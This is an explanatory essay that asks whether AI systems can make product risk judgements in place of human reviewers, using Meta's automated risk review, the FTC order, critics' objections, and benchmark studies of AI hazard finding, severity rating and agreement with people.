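# Can AI make risk judgements in place of human reviewers, and how would one test it?

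## What risk reviewers decide, and the argument for letting AI decide it

Risk reviewers decide whether a product, a change or a piece of content is safe enough to go ahead. Technology companies employ them to review new features before release, and hospitals, banks and laboratories have their own versions of risk review. A reviewer's risk judgement covers what could go wrong, how likely and how bad that is, and whether the thing under review may go ahead. Some companies now give part of this work to AI. Whether they should depends on what the work involves, including the steps that lead up to the final yes or no.

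### The steps of a risk judgement

Suppose a team wants its messaging app to suggest new contacts, using the address books on people's phones. The reviewer first works out what could go wrong. The feature might show a woman's new account to the ex-partner she moved away from, or suggest a psychiatrist's patients to one another. The reviewer has to identify these harms without being given a list, and the team that built the feature may not have thought of them. The reviewer then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and judges the safeguards. If users can opt out, for example, the reviewer considers whether that protects someone whose number is in a stranger's phone. Finally, the reviewer approves the feature, approves it on conditions, blocks it, or passes it to someone with more expertise. When an AI reviewer passes a case to a person, this is called escalation.

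A mistake at the start of a review can lead to the wrong decision even if the later steps are done well. For example, a reviewer who doesn't consider how an ex-partner could misuse a feature can weigh every other harm correctly and still approve a dangerous feature.

Much of the evidence about AI comes from work that resembles risk review but is easier to score. A content moderator who applies a rule against selling firearms can compare the post with the rule, and someone else has already decided which harms matter. A bank's model predicts whether a borrower will default, and within a few years the bank learns how the loan turned out. A risk reviewer often has neither a complete rule to apply nor a later outcome to check her decision against. If she blocks a feature, nobody learns what it would have done, and if she approves it, any harm may take years to surface and people may never trace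 it back to the feature.

### Classifiers, language models and their errors

An AI reviewer is a system that makes risk judgements in place of a human reviewer. It can be a classifier or an LLM judge. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort cases into fixed categories or score them. For example, it might score each proposed change by how likely it is to touch health data. An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) instructed to rate or decide cases. It might read the design document for the contact feature, then decide whether the feature endangers anyone and on what conditions it may launch.

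Both can fail in two directions. If the AI reviewer clears the contact feature and the ex-partner finds the woman, that is a missed risk, or false negative. If it blocks a harmless change to the colour of a button, that is a false alarm, or false positive. To turn these into rates, imagine a company that reviews 10,000 changes a year, of which 100 are in truth seriously risky:

| | AI reviewer flags | AI reviewer clears |
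|---|---|---|
| 100 seriously risky changes | 80 | 20 (missed risks) |
| 9,900 harmless changes | 495 (false alarms) | 9,405 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are actually high-risk, here 1%. Sensitivity is the share of serious risks that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it clears, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal any of these rates. A system that cleared all 10,000 changes would be 99% accurate but miss every serious risk.

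### Meta's product risk review

For years, Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, relied almost entirely on human reviewers to assess the risks of new features. Before a launch, they checked whether a feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or help spread misleading or toxic content, and the feature could not launch until they approved it. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, published by the American broadcaster NPR on 31 May 2025, Allyn and Bond (2025) described this process and reported, from internal documents, that Meta was about to stop using it by default and automate up to 90% of all risk assessments.

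Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases it then gets an "instant decision" that lists the areas of risk and the requirements the project has to meet, and the team verifies before launch that it has met them. The product team also decides whether a person should review the project, either because it raises new risks or because the team wants more feedback. The technology news site The Information had reported in February that Meta's privacy teams might lose their authority over decisions to delay a launch, according to EMARKETER, a market research firm.

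Meta was shifting analysis from reviewers to software and letting product teams decide when to ask a reviewer at all. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected mainly to the second change. He told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, that the company does not primarily evaluate them on privacy, and that some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking that missed significant risks. His objection would apply even if the AI were excellent, because it would still get its facts from a team that Meta evaluates partly on how fast it launches.

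Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. Allyn and Bond noted that the internal documents showed Meta considering automation in sensitive areas as well, including AI safety, youth risk and what the company calls integrity, which includes violent content and falsehoods. Both accounts can be true, because most changes in a sensitive area may be trivial, such as new wording on a parental-control screen. But somebody has to decide which changes are low-risk, and that is itself a risk judgement. It is arguably the most important one, since a dangerous change wrongly classed as low-risk would launch without any reviewer seeing it.

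Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, went further in an interview with the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, saying "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the system applies rules that people had written in advance. Experts had looked at the decisions they kept making and turned the ones they could into rules, such as when a product must delete data. Anything that the automated review flags, or that the rules do not cover, goes to a person. The system was to cover privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security first, with accessibility and intellectual property likely to follow.

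If that description is right, much of the system matches cases to rules, as a moderator does, and has less to do with judging risk. That makes the 90% figure less alarming. But judgement is still needed to determine from the questionnaire which rules apply and whether the project poses a danger that no rule mentions. Launching a project on an instant decision, without a reviewer looking at it, in effect means deciding that it poses no such danger. If that decision is wrong, users suffer the same harm whether or not Meta calls it a risk decision.

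In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, relayed an internal memo obtained by Business Insider, in which Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for product, explained the cuts. Protti wrote that moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to automated ones had made compliance "more accurate and reliable", and that Meta therefore needed fewer people in some areas. He did not say how many jobs were cut. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), relaying the New York Times, put the number above 100. It also reported that AI reviews low-risk updates, which people audit later, while people still review high-risk or novel ones. CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* reported that at least 100 people were losing their jobs or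 moving to other ones.

Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* pointed out that the published parts of Protti's memo mention automation but never AI, and that Meta had hired heavily in the early 2020s and may simply have outgrown some manual processes. The job cuts are evidence that Meta trusts its new process enough to depend on it, but they don't show how well the process works.

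Protti gave Meta's own account in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* in March 2026. By then he was describing AI as the core of the programme. He wrote that it fills in parts of the documentation, lists the requirements that apply to a product, and scans proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases AI does "a first pass" and experts double-check it. He also described the goal as a culture in which manual processes are the fallback and not the default. It is unclear whether experts check every first pass before launch or audit a sample of low-risk cases later, as The Week described in October. AI assists reviewers if they check every case, but it replaces them for low-risk cases if they only audit a sample later. Such an audit can find a missed risk only after users have encountered it.

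Protti wrote that the programme addresses concerns "faster and more accurately" than before, but he gave no figure. Meta's public statements on the system from May 2025 to March 2026 contain no sensitivity or specificity, no rate of disagreement between the AI and reviewers, and no audit results, and neither does the press coverage. A figure may exist in a document that reporters have missed, but as far as the public record shows, the only support for the accuracy claim is Meta's own statement. Meta has given other numbers, including tens of thousands of reviews a year and over $8 billion invested in its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec*. It even published comparative results for its AI content moderation in March 2026, as San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With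 AI* reported.

### What the regulator's order requires

Meta reviews products for privacy partly because it is legally required to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, put the company under an order in 2012. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Meta had broken that order, and it obtained a $5 billion penalty and stricter duties. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) sets out those duties.

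Under Part VII of the order, Meta must conduct a privacy review before it implements any new or modified product, service or practice. The review must assess the risks to users' personal information, the safeguards that control those risks, and whether users get sufficient notice and, where necessary, give consent. Meta must then record the outcome, such as approval, conditional approval or rejection. These steps are close to those of a risk judgement set out above. If the risk is material, Meta must also write a longer report that lists any known safeguards it decided against and explains why. Material risks include those from completely new products, products directed at minors, and products that involve health, financial or biometric information.

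Part VII does not say that a person must carry out the review. It does mention "manual reviews" elsewhere, as one way Meta may monitor outside developers, which makes the omission more significant. Meta must also adjust its programme in light of new or more efficient technological methods for controlling risk, which reads more like an invitation to automate than a ban. People are still accountable for the result. Meta must name qualified employees who are responsible for the programme, and according to an FTC fact sheet, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify compliance and faces personal civil and criminal penalties.

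The order is stricter about proof. Every two years, for twenty years, an independent assessor must judge how effectively Meta runs the programme and name the evidence for each finding, such as documents, interviews, or sampling and testing. No finding may rest primarily on what Meta's management asserts. An assessor who took this seriously would want something like the table of errors above for any automated review. Part VIII, which governs these assessments, requires Meta to send them to the FTC but not to publish them. The order is also narrower than Meta's programme because it concerns personal information. It doesn't cover a review of whether a recommendation algorithm spreads falsehoods unless personal data is involved.

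### The critics and Meta's answer

In Britain the dispute concerned a different law, the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess how illegal content and harm to children could arise on their services. Those assessments must be "suitable and sufficient". A week after the NPR story, a group of charities and experts wrote to Ofcom, the communications regulator. In their letter, the Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025), they asked Ofcom to declare that an assessment produced wholly or mostly by automation would not normally meet the standard. Like Krieger, the signatories objected as much to product teams assessing themselves as to the AI. They also asked whether Meta should assess the risks of the new process.

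Meta said the letter deliberately misstated its approach. "We are not using AI to make decisions about risk," a spokesperson said, according to The Guardian's *UK campaigners raise alarm over report of Meta plan to use AI* (2025). Meta said experts had built a tool that helps teams see which legal and policy requirements apply to a product. Ofcom said it was considering the concerns. Figueiredo (2025), in *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern*, reported that the regulator also said the staff who completed, reviewed and approved an assessment must sign it. A signature shows who is responsible for the assessment, but not how much of the thinking that person did.

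Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, raise a more theoretical objection. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, they argue that AI replicates patterns from its training, while a main purpose of risk assessment is to notice new risks. They add that a model trained on Meta's past approvals would learn Meta's past threshold for approval, so if the company had habitually released harmful products, the model would approve more of them.

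These are separate claims, and the second is stronger. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji argue from the nature of the technology that AI cannot find new risks. This can be tested, but they cite no test. It is hard to dispute the second claim, that a model trained on bad verdicts will tend to reproduce them. But it may not apply to Meta, which has not said that it trains the system on past approvals, and according to Sherman, experts write the rules. Rules that experts draw from years of their own decisions could still have the same flaw.

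### The argument in six premises

Meta has never set out its case as a formal argument. But a company that lets AI make risk judgements in place of reviewers needs something like the following to be true:

1. AI can do the parts of the work: find what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe it is, judge the safeguards, and reach a verdict or escalate.
2. AI agrees with reviewers about as well as reviewers agree with each other.
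3. The reviewers' verdict is a sound standard, so that agreeing with it is a sign of being right.
4. The AI's errors cost no more than the reviewers' errors.
5. The AI's performance in testing holds for the cases that come later.
6. If it stopped holding, someone would notice.

These premises imply that the company can hand over the judgements without making anyone less safe. The second and third support that conclusion only together, because an AI reviewer that matches human verdicts perfectly also repeats every mistake in them, which is Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji's worry in another form. A company could do without both premises if it had another way to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, such as a record of which products later caused harm, but that record is sparse for most risk judgements. The fourth premise is separate because some errors do much more harm than others of the same kind.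 Two systems can each miss 20 risks in 100, but one may miss 20 awkward privacy notices while the other misses the risk from the ex-partner.

Meta's public defence addresses only some of these premises. Limiting automation to low-risk cases is a reason to accept the fourth, provided the cases are sorted correctly, because mistakes on trivial changes do little harm. Auditing automated decisions is relevant to the sixth. The claim of greater accuracy would support the second or the fourth if Meta said what it had measured and what it had compared the results with. Meta's statements don't address the fifth, that a system that did well on last year's products will do well on next year's.

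### The comparison with real reviewers

Defenders of automation make the good point that critics compare AI with an ideal human reviewer, while actual review is slow. Protti wrote that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in forms just to start a review, and The Week reported that executives' frustration with the risk team for slowing product development had probably contributed to the cuts. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that people "can only do so much in a period of time", and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, with human checks on it. Across tens of thousands of reviews a year, tired people will also treat similar cases differently, while software that applies a written rule at least applies the same one each time.

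Human reviewers also miss problems. In a proposal to modify the 2020 order, the FTC alleged that coding errors in Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13, had put children into group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved. The allegation covers December 2017 to July 2019, long before the new process. It is imperfect evidence against reviewers, because a person reading a design document cannot see a bug in the code, but it suggests that software that scans code could help catch such errors.

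A worse case is an internal Meta policy that allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, public-policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji cite the policy to show what an AI would learn from Meta, but it also shows that human sign-off can fail badly. Their article relays reports that Zuckerberg largely ignored staff who objected to giving minors access to such chatbots. If so, part of the failure occurred above the reviewers' level, and replacing them with AI would not have fixed it and might have removed the people who objected. A former executive made a related complaint to Allyn and Bond, that the new process would mean less scrutiny and less opposition. A measure of accuracy would not capture the loss of opposition.

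The defenders are right that an AI reviewer does not have to be flawless. Rejecting it for errors that a company's own staff make just as often protects nobody. The second and fourth premises already allow for this, since both compare the AI with reviewers as they are. But people who claim that AI does better than real reviewers tend not to give the real reviewers' error rate on the same cases, judged by the same standard. Meta has not given that number in its accounts of the programme either. Replacing reviewers is also only one of the options. Krieger, though critical of Meta, saw room to streamline its reviews through automation, but thought that quality would suffer if the company pushed it too far. How much a company can automate before quality suffers depends on which steps of the judgement the AI can do.

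## Finding a risk and weighing it

The first premise is that AI can do each part of a reviewer's work. Much of the evidence for this comes from reading tests, in which a model has to find something a document states. A reviewer also has to notice risks the document doesn't mention and weigh how much each risk matters, and a system that reads very well can still be poor at both.

Suppose the makers of a running app propose a feature called Run Together. It shows users popular routes nearby, with the first names of people who often run there and the times they usually go. According to the proposal, the app keeps location data for two years, and runners can hide themselves in the settings.

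An AI can find out how long the app keeps location data by extracting the answer from the proposal. But the proposal doesn't mention that a man could use the feature to learn that a particular woman runs alone by the canal at six every morning. To notice that risk, a reviewer has to imagine what people might do with the feature. The reviewer then has to weigh how likely such misuse is, how badly someone could get hurt, and whether the setting helps if few runners ever open it. An AI reviewer might notice the risk of stalking and still wrongly approve the feature, having listed stalking ninth of twelve risks, between battery drain and inaccurate distances.

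### Extracting what a document states

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, runs technical privacy reviews in which staff examine a product's requirements, design, code and network traffic. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *How Privacy-Savvy Are Large Language Models?*, from the company's privacy office, tested whether language models could help. They used three tasks:

- In about 8,800 sentences from privacy policies and agreements, the model had to mark the words that name a type of personal data, such as an ID number.
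- In a dataset of similar size, it had to detect ten legal points, such as how long a company stores data or how users can delete it.
- In about 2,300 passages, each paired with one question, it had to find the answer, which appeared only once.

Liu and colleagues scored the first two tasks mainly by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall, or sensitivity (the share of the right answers that the model finds). F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and a perfect score is 100%. On marking personal data, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 99.8% and GPT-4o 99.6%, while the best of the older, smaller models scored 91.8%. GPT-4o scored 94.5% on the legal points. But on the questions, the large models' answers matched the correct wording exactly only 32% to 53% of the time.

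That last result looks worse than it is. Most of the large models had a recall of 100% on the questions and a precision of 50% to 69%, so their answers generally contained the right words with unnecessary ones around them, and a reviewer could still use many of those answers. Some of the published scores are also wrong. For example, GPT-4's F1 on the legal points is higher than both its precision and its recall, which is arithmetically impossible.

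The models date from 2024, and later ones may well do better. But even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model can review risk, because none of the tasks required judging whether anything was risky. A model with a perfect score might be able to report that Run Together keeps location data for two years, but not to judge whether it should.

Extraction can still save reviewers a lot of time. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates products for families, has reviewers answer seven questions about a product's privacy policy, such as whether the company sells personal data. Kelly, Graham and Garton (2024) described in *Human-AI Productivity* how the organisation trained models on its reviewers' past work to highlight passages relevant to each question. They estimated that this cut the time for a rating from 60 minutes to 15, and the cost from $31.25 to $7.81. Reviewers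 still confirm each highlighted passage and decide what the company does with the data, and a second person checks the rating before publication.

These are the organisation's own estimates, not the results of a controlled trial. Much of the saving comes from reviewers no longer reading the whole policy, which used to take about 30 minutes. Reading only the highlighted passages makes sense when the questions are fixed, but in a risk review it would make reviewers less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

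### Noticing what nobody stated

Privacy impact assessments offer a more direct test of whether a model notices risks. In these documents, an organisation describes how a system uses personal data and what could go wrong. American federal agencies have to publish them. For *PIA-Bench*, Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) removed the agencies' risk analysis from 73 assessments and gave five models the remaining system descriptions. Each model could list up to ten risks. GPT-5.5 compared the lists with the 451 risks the agencies had documented.

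GPT-5.4-mini had the best overall result, finding on average 42% of the risks in an assessment. Some of those matches need no understanding of the system, because many privacy risks are generic. When Zheng and colleagues scored assessments against the risk analysis of a different, randomly chosen system, 19% of the risks still matched. GPT-5.4-mini's higher score shows that it used the system descriptions, but it missed more than half of the risks the agencies had recorded.

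The five models together missed 31% of the risks about security breaches and unauthorised access, and 91% of those about people's ability to see, correct or challenge their records. Unauthorised access threatens almost any system that holds personal data, so a model can identify it from few details of the case, but whether someone can correct a wrong record depends on how the particular agency works. On this evidence, a model reviewing Run Together would be more likely to identify the risk that hackers steal the location data than the risk that a runner can't get a false entry removed.

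The models may be better than these figures suggest. More than half of the risks that GPT-5.4-mini listed matched nothing in the agency's analysis, and no expert judged whether those were padding or real risks that the agency had overlooked. Zheng and colleagues also tested only small models, four open ones and the small version of GPT-5.4, and graded them with a stronger model than any they tested. A stronger model would probably find more risks, but it is hard to tell how many more. GPT-5.4-mini's F1 of 0.40 was only slightly better than the 0.37 of Llama 3.1 8B, a much older model.

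In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had product safety professionals judge ChatGPT 3.5's analyses of six consumer products, including hammers, window blinds and bath toys, from November 2023. They used failure mode and effects analysis, in which an engineer lists the ways a product can fail, scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to rank the failures. The professionals thought ChatGPT was better at brainstorming failures and remedies than at the other tasks. They also found errors, and considered its guidance too generic and "occasionally outlandish". Collier and colleagues saw similar strengths and weaknesses in other models.

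The choice of products probably helped ChatGPT with the brainstorming. Collier and colleagues picked them from recall records because their hazards were already known. Window blind cords, for example, have strangled hundreds of children since the 1970s. A model trained on reports of such accidents can list the hazard from memory, but a feature that has not launched has no accident reports.

Engineers have also tried language models on larger systems, where the number of possible failures is a problem. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers map which parts of a system control which others, then ask how each control action could be unsafe and what might cause that. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios that could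 lead to them. A model can write out all 320 scenarios, but some may be wrong.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to analyse the safety of an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that using ChatGPT without human intervention might be inadequate because it is unreliable, but they were more hopeful about careful use. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out analyses on their own and found weaknesses in both.

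AI agents now produce entire hazard studies. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) includes an agent's hazard and operability study (HAZOP) of an ammonia process. In a HAZOP, a team of engineers normally goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, the pressure rose or the flow stopped. The agent covered 67 such deviations and 72 scenarios. No team has reviewed the study, so nobody knows how many hazards it missed or how many of its scenarios an engineer would reject.

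Threat modelling, in which security engineers work out how someone might attack a system, has the same problem. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes AI agents that draw up attack trees, which break an attack into steps. A panel of language models scored the trees, and a judge from a different model family came within one grade of the panel 97.6% of the time. This agreement is good evidence that the scores don't depend on one model family, but weak evidence that the trees are complete, because both families could overlook the same attack, as the paper acknowledges. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a proposal for AI-assisted threat modelling, noted that there was no agreed benchmark for evaluating a threat model.

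### Weighing how much a risk matters

To test how well AI weighs risks, researchers need cases that experts have already rated for seriousness, and carmakers have many of them. Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate a dangerous situation on how badly people could get hurt, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A fixed table turns the three ratings into one of five classes. The lowest, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, and the other four run from A to D, with D the most demanding.

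For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 real cases, rated by certified safety engineers, in which a car produces power the driver didn't ask for. They tested nine models on 1,000 of these, giving them three worked examples each time. GPT-5.5 had the highest F1 for the safety class, but it was only 0.26 (averaged so that rare classes count as much as common ones). It chose the same class as the engineers in 41.5% of cases. Wu and colleagues also wrote a few simple rules based on factors such as speed, weather and the type of road user, and these beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

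In one case, a car is slowing down at 40 km/h as someone crosses the road 33 metres ahead. A model gave the same severity and frequency ratings as the engineers, but it underestimated the driver's chance of avoiding the collision. That one rating moved the case from class B to class D.

That error was a false alarm, and would have led the carmaker to do some unnecessary engineering. The models also often missed risks. They put 14.9% of the cases that the engineers had placed in classes A to C into QM. This rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning before answering. Yet most of the models became more accurate overall, presumably because so many of the cases do belong in QM. A company that chose its prompt by accuracy could easily have picked the one that missed more risks.

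Wu and colleagues argue that the models find hazards well but rate them badly. Their evidence for the poor rating is much stronger than their evidence for the good finding. The models named the people at risk almost perfectly, but the input already listed the road users and the malfunction, so this was closer to extracting information than to noticing a hazard. The models scored only about 0.2 out of 1 on describing how the malfunction leads to the accident.

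The comparison with people is rough. Two engineers independently checked each case and agreed about 90% of the time, but they were checking work that other engineers had already done, which makes agreement easier. The models may also have lacked the conventions that engineers learn on the job, and training on past ratings might narrow the gap. Stronger models than GPT-5.5 have appeared since. Still, none of the nine recent models tested came close to being able to assign safety classes without an engineer.

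Older models show a similar pattern when they do security analysts' work. In *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini sorted articles about possible threats by whether analysts should follow them up. They often caught over 90% of the relevant articles, but most of the articles they accepted were not relevant. They scored an article's urgency correctly only 55% to 60% of the time.

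A company might therefore give AI a coarser task, such as sorting projects into high and low risk and leaving the high-risk ones to people. Bennati and Bozdag, privacy engineers at the mapping company HERE Technologies and at Uber, tried this in *Automating Technical Privacy Reviews Using LLMs* (2024). They reported accuracy of up to 90% when they built decision trees into their prompts for GPT-4, though at a high cost. They concluded that language models were not suited to full reviews without supervision because the models struggled to reach factual and logical conclusions.

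Accuracy of 90% may be enough to shorten a queue, but it doesn't measure how many of the high-risk projects the system missed. Bennati and Bozdag named high-risk projects skipping review as one of the errors that triage has to avoid.

### What the submission leaves out

Even a reviewer who is good at noticing and weighing risks can only work with the available facts. Suppose schools also use the running app for their athletics clubs, so Run Together would show strangers children's first names and the times they train. The proposal doesn't mention this because another team manages the school accounts. Neither a person nor an AI could find this risk in the proposal, but a person who remembers that schools use the app can call that team and ask.

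Bennati and Bozdag warned that poor documentation can cause reviewers to overlook serious privacy concerns, and they used language models to check whether the documentation was complete. This works well for finding an empty field or a missing section. It is less likely to help with the school accounts, because the form has no field for them. A reviewer would still have to notice that children might use the feature before asking about the schools.

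Documents can also look more finished than they are. In *ChemE-as-Code*, a reviewer found equipment datasheets marked "final", which got them through an automatic check, although the project's rules said they should stay drafts until someone had checked them.

One remedy is to stop treating an omission as evidence that a risk is absent. Kelly and colleagues point out that a company may sell data even if its privacy policy doesn't mention it. Common Sense's reviewers therefore record the omission instead of assuming that the company doesn't sell data. An AI reviewer could apply the same rule by escalating any proposal that doesn't specify whether children will use the feature. But someone would first have to add children to the list of things that every proposal must address.

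A company can also give the AI reviewer more to look at. ByteDance's reviewers examine code and network traffic, which show what a product does even if the team forgot to mention it. An AI with the same access might find the school accounts by itself. An AI that has only a questionnaire filled in by the product team, as in the process Meta described, depends on what that team knows and chooses to write.

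An AI reviewer could also send questions back to the team, as a person would, but it is still unclear whether it would ask the right ones. Zheng et al. and Wu et al. both had their models answer from a fixed description alone, so neither study tested whether a model can tell which fact is missing.

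## Measuring agreement between AI and reviewers

The second premise is that AI agrees with reviewers about as well as reviewers agree with each other. Researchers test this by having people and an AI decide the same cases, then counting how often the decisions match. The result depends heavily on how they measure agreement and whose decisions they compare.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

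The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose an expert and an AI each go through the same 1,000 reviews. Each marks 50 as high-risk, but they have only 20 of those in common:

| | AI marks high-risk | AI clears |
|---|---|---|
| Expert marks high-risk (50) | 20 | 30 |
| Expert clears (950) | 30 | 920 |

The AI and the expert agree on 940 of the 1,000 reviews (94%), but the AI cleared 30 of the 50 reviews (60%) that the expert considered high-risk. A system that cleared all 1,000 without reading any would agree with the expert 95% of the time.

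Because most reviews are harmless, two raters will agree on most of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement. C is the agreement the two would reach if each marked the same number of reviews but picked them at random. In the example, both would mark a given review as high-risk 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and both would clear it 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so C is 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0, which is what the system that clears everything scores, means no more agreement than chance would produce.

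Kappa is a better measure than percent agreement, but a company that chose its AI reviewer by kappa alone could still choose badly, because kappa gives missed risks and false alarms the same weight and they are rarely equally harmful. Suppose a second AI catches 40 of the expert's 50 high-risk reviews and also flags 110 harmless ones. Its agreement with the expert is 88% and its kappa is about 0.35, slightly lower than the first AI's. The company would therefore pick the first AI, which misses 30 risks, over the second, which misses 10.

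Kappa also changes with the base rate. If half of the test cases were high-risk and the second AI made errors at the same rates as before, its kappa would be about 0.68 instead of 0.35. Researchers often use test sets with many high-risk cases, because otherwise they would have to label hundreds of harmless cases to find a few dozen high-risk ones. A kappa from such a test doesn't predict the kappa in a review queue where 1 case in 20 is high-risk.

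Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance. It is 1 − D/E, where D is the observed disagreement and E is the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, and some ratings can be missing because it compares only ratings of the same case. It can also take account of an ordered scale, so that a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Basic kappa treats both as complete disagreements, though weighted kappa does not. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative alpha means that raters disagree more than they would by chance. For the expert and the first AI, alpha is also about 0.37.

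### Rating how private a text is

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, 2025) reports the largest of these comparisons on privacy. Thirteen language models and 677 survey participants from 45 countries rated how private 250 texts were, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The texts included tweets, online reviews, work emails and posts about mental health. Each model rated every text five times. Each participant rated 20 texts, which gave each text about 55 human raters.

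The participants often disagreed, with an alpha of 0.39. Their comments suggest they understood privacy differently. One rated each text by how embarrassed the writer would feel if it weren't anonymous. Another chose "harmless" whenever the text didn't identify the writer, whatever else it revealed. An anonymous post about a breakdown could easily get a 5 from the first participant and a 1 from the second.

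The seven closed models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had an alpha of 0.84. The six open models had an alpha of 0.37, largely because of the small ones. The two smallest had an alpha of 0.13 with each other, while the two largest had an alpha of 0.83.

The models closely matched the average human rating of a text, but they matched individual participants only about as well as participants matched each other. Meisenbacher and colleagues concluded that language models can represent a general human view of privacy but not the range of individual views. All the models' ratings together cost under $20, compared with £2,031 for the participants'.

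On average the models rated the texts as slightly more private than people did, 2.6 against 2.4, but the small open models account for the difference. The smallest Llama model averaged 3.6, while the three GPT models averaged 2.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 2.1. The GPT models gave almost every tweet a 1, while people gave the tweets 1.6 on average. So several of the models that a company would be more likely to use were less cautious than people, which makes them more likely to miss risks.

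### Comparing a model with an average

Meisenbacher and colleagues point out that the models agreed with the average rating much better than people agreed with each other. This comparison favours the models, so it supports the second premise less than it seems to. The models were compared with an average of 55 ratings, which is easier to match than any one person's ratings because individual quirks largely cancel out. The participants were compared with one another, without that averaging.

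A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose each rating is the sum of a shared opinion about the text and the rater's own quirk, and that different people's quirks are unrelated. An alpha of 0.39 then means that two people's ratings have a correlation of about r = 0.39. The correlation between one person's ratings and the average of n others' is r / √(r + (1 − r)/n), which is about 0.62 for 54 others. The same person's ratings therefore appear to agree much better with the group than with another individual.

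A fair test would therefore compare one person with the average of the others, and the model with that same average. Meisenbacher and colleagues don't report this comparison. They report an average agreement of 0.54 between two participants, but two people who each rated 20 of the 250 texts would typically have only one or two in common, too few for a reliable figure.

The calculation also explains why the models matched individuals less well. Even a model that predicted the shared opinion of every text exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.62 with one person's ratings, because it couldn't predict that person's quirks. The weaker match is therefore only weak evidence against the models.

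The larger models may well pass the fair test. If so, they would have an advantage, because a company normally sends a proposal to one reviewer, not 55, and that reviewer's quirks affect the verdict.

However, the participants were lay people. Their average opinion is a sensible standard for how private a text feels, but a poor one for risk. For example, the Run Together feature shows runners' first names and usual times. Many people might rate "Anna, 6 a.m., canal path" as mostly harmless because it contains no surname or address, but a privacy reviewer would see that a stalker could find Anna without them. A model that perfectly predicted the lay average would make the same mistake. Participants also didn't have to work out what harm a text could cause or decide whether to allow something.

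### Rating an assistant's replies

*User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), another study of privacy, reached a less encouraging conclusion. It used 90 scenarios in which an AI assistant handles private information, for example by answering an email on someone's behalf. GPT-5 wrote one reply for each scenario. Then 94 American participants rated how helpful the replies were and how well they protected privacy, with at least five people rating each reply. Five language models, including GPT-5, answered the same questions five times each.

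The participants again agreed poorly, with an alpha of 0.36. For instance, two people found it acceptable for a reply to include a temporary password, while the others thought nobody should send passwords by email. Each model gave nearly the same judgements from one run to the next, with alphas from 0.88 to 0.98. The alpha across all five models was 0.78.

But the models did not closely estimate even the average participant's ratings. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the replies in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On privacy, the correlation ranged from 0.07 for Mistral 7B, a small open model, to 0.68 for GPT-5. On helpfulness, no model got above 0.34.

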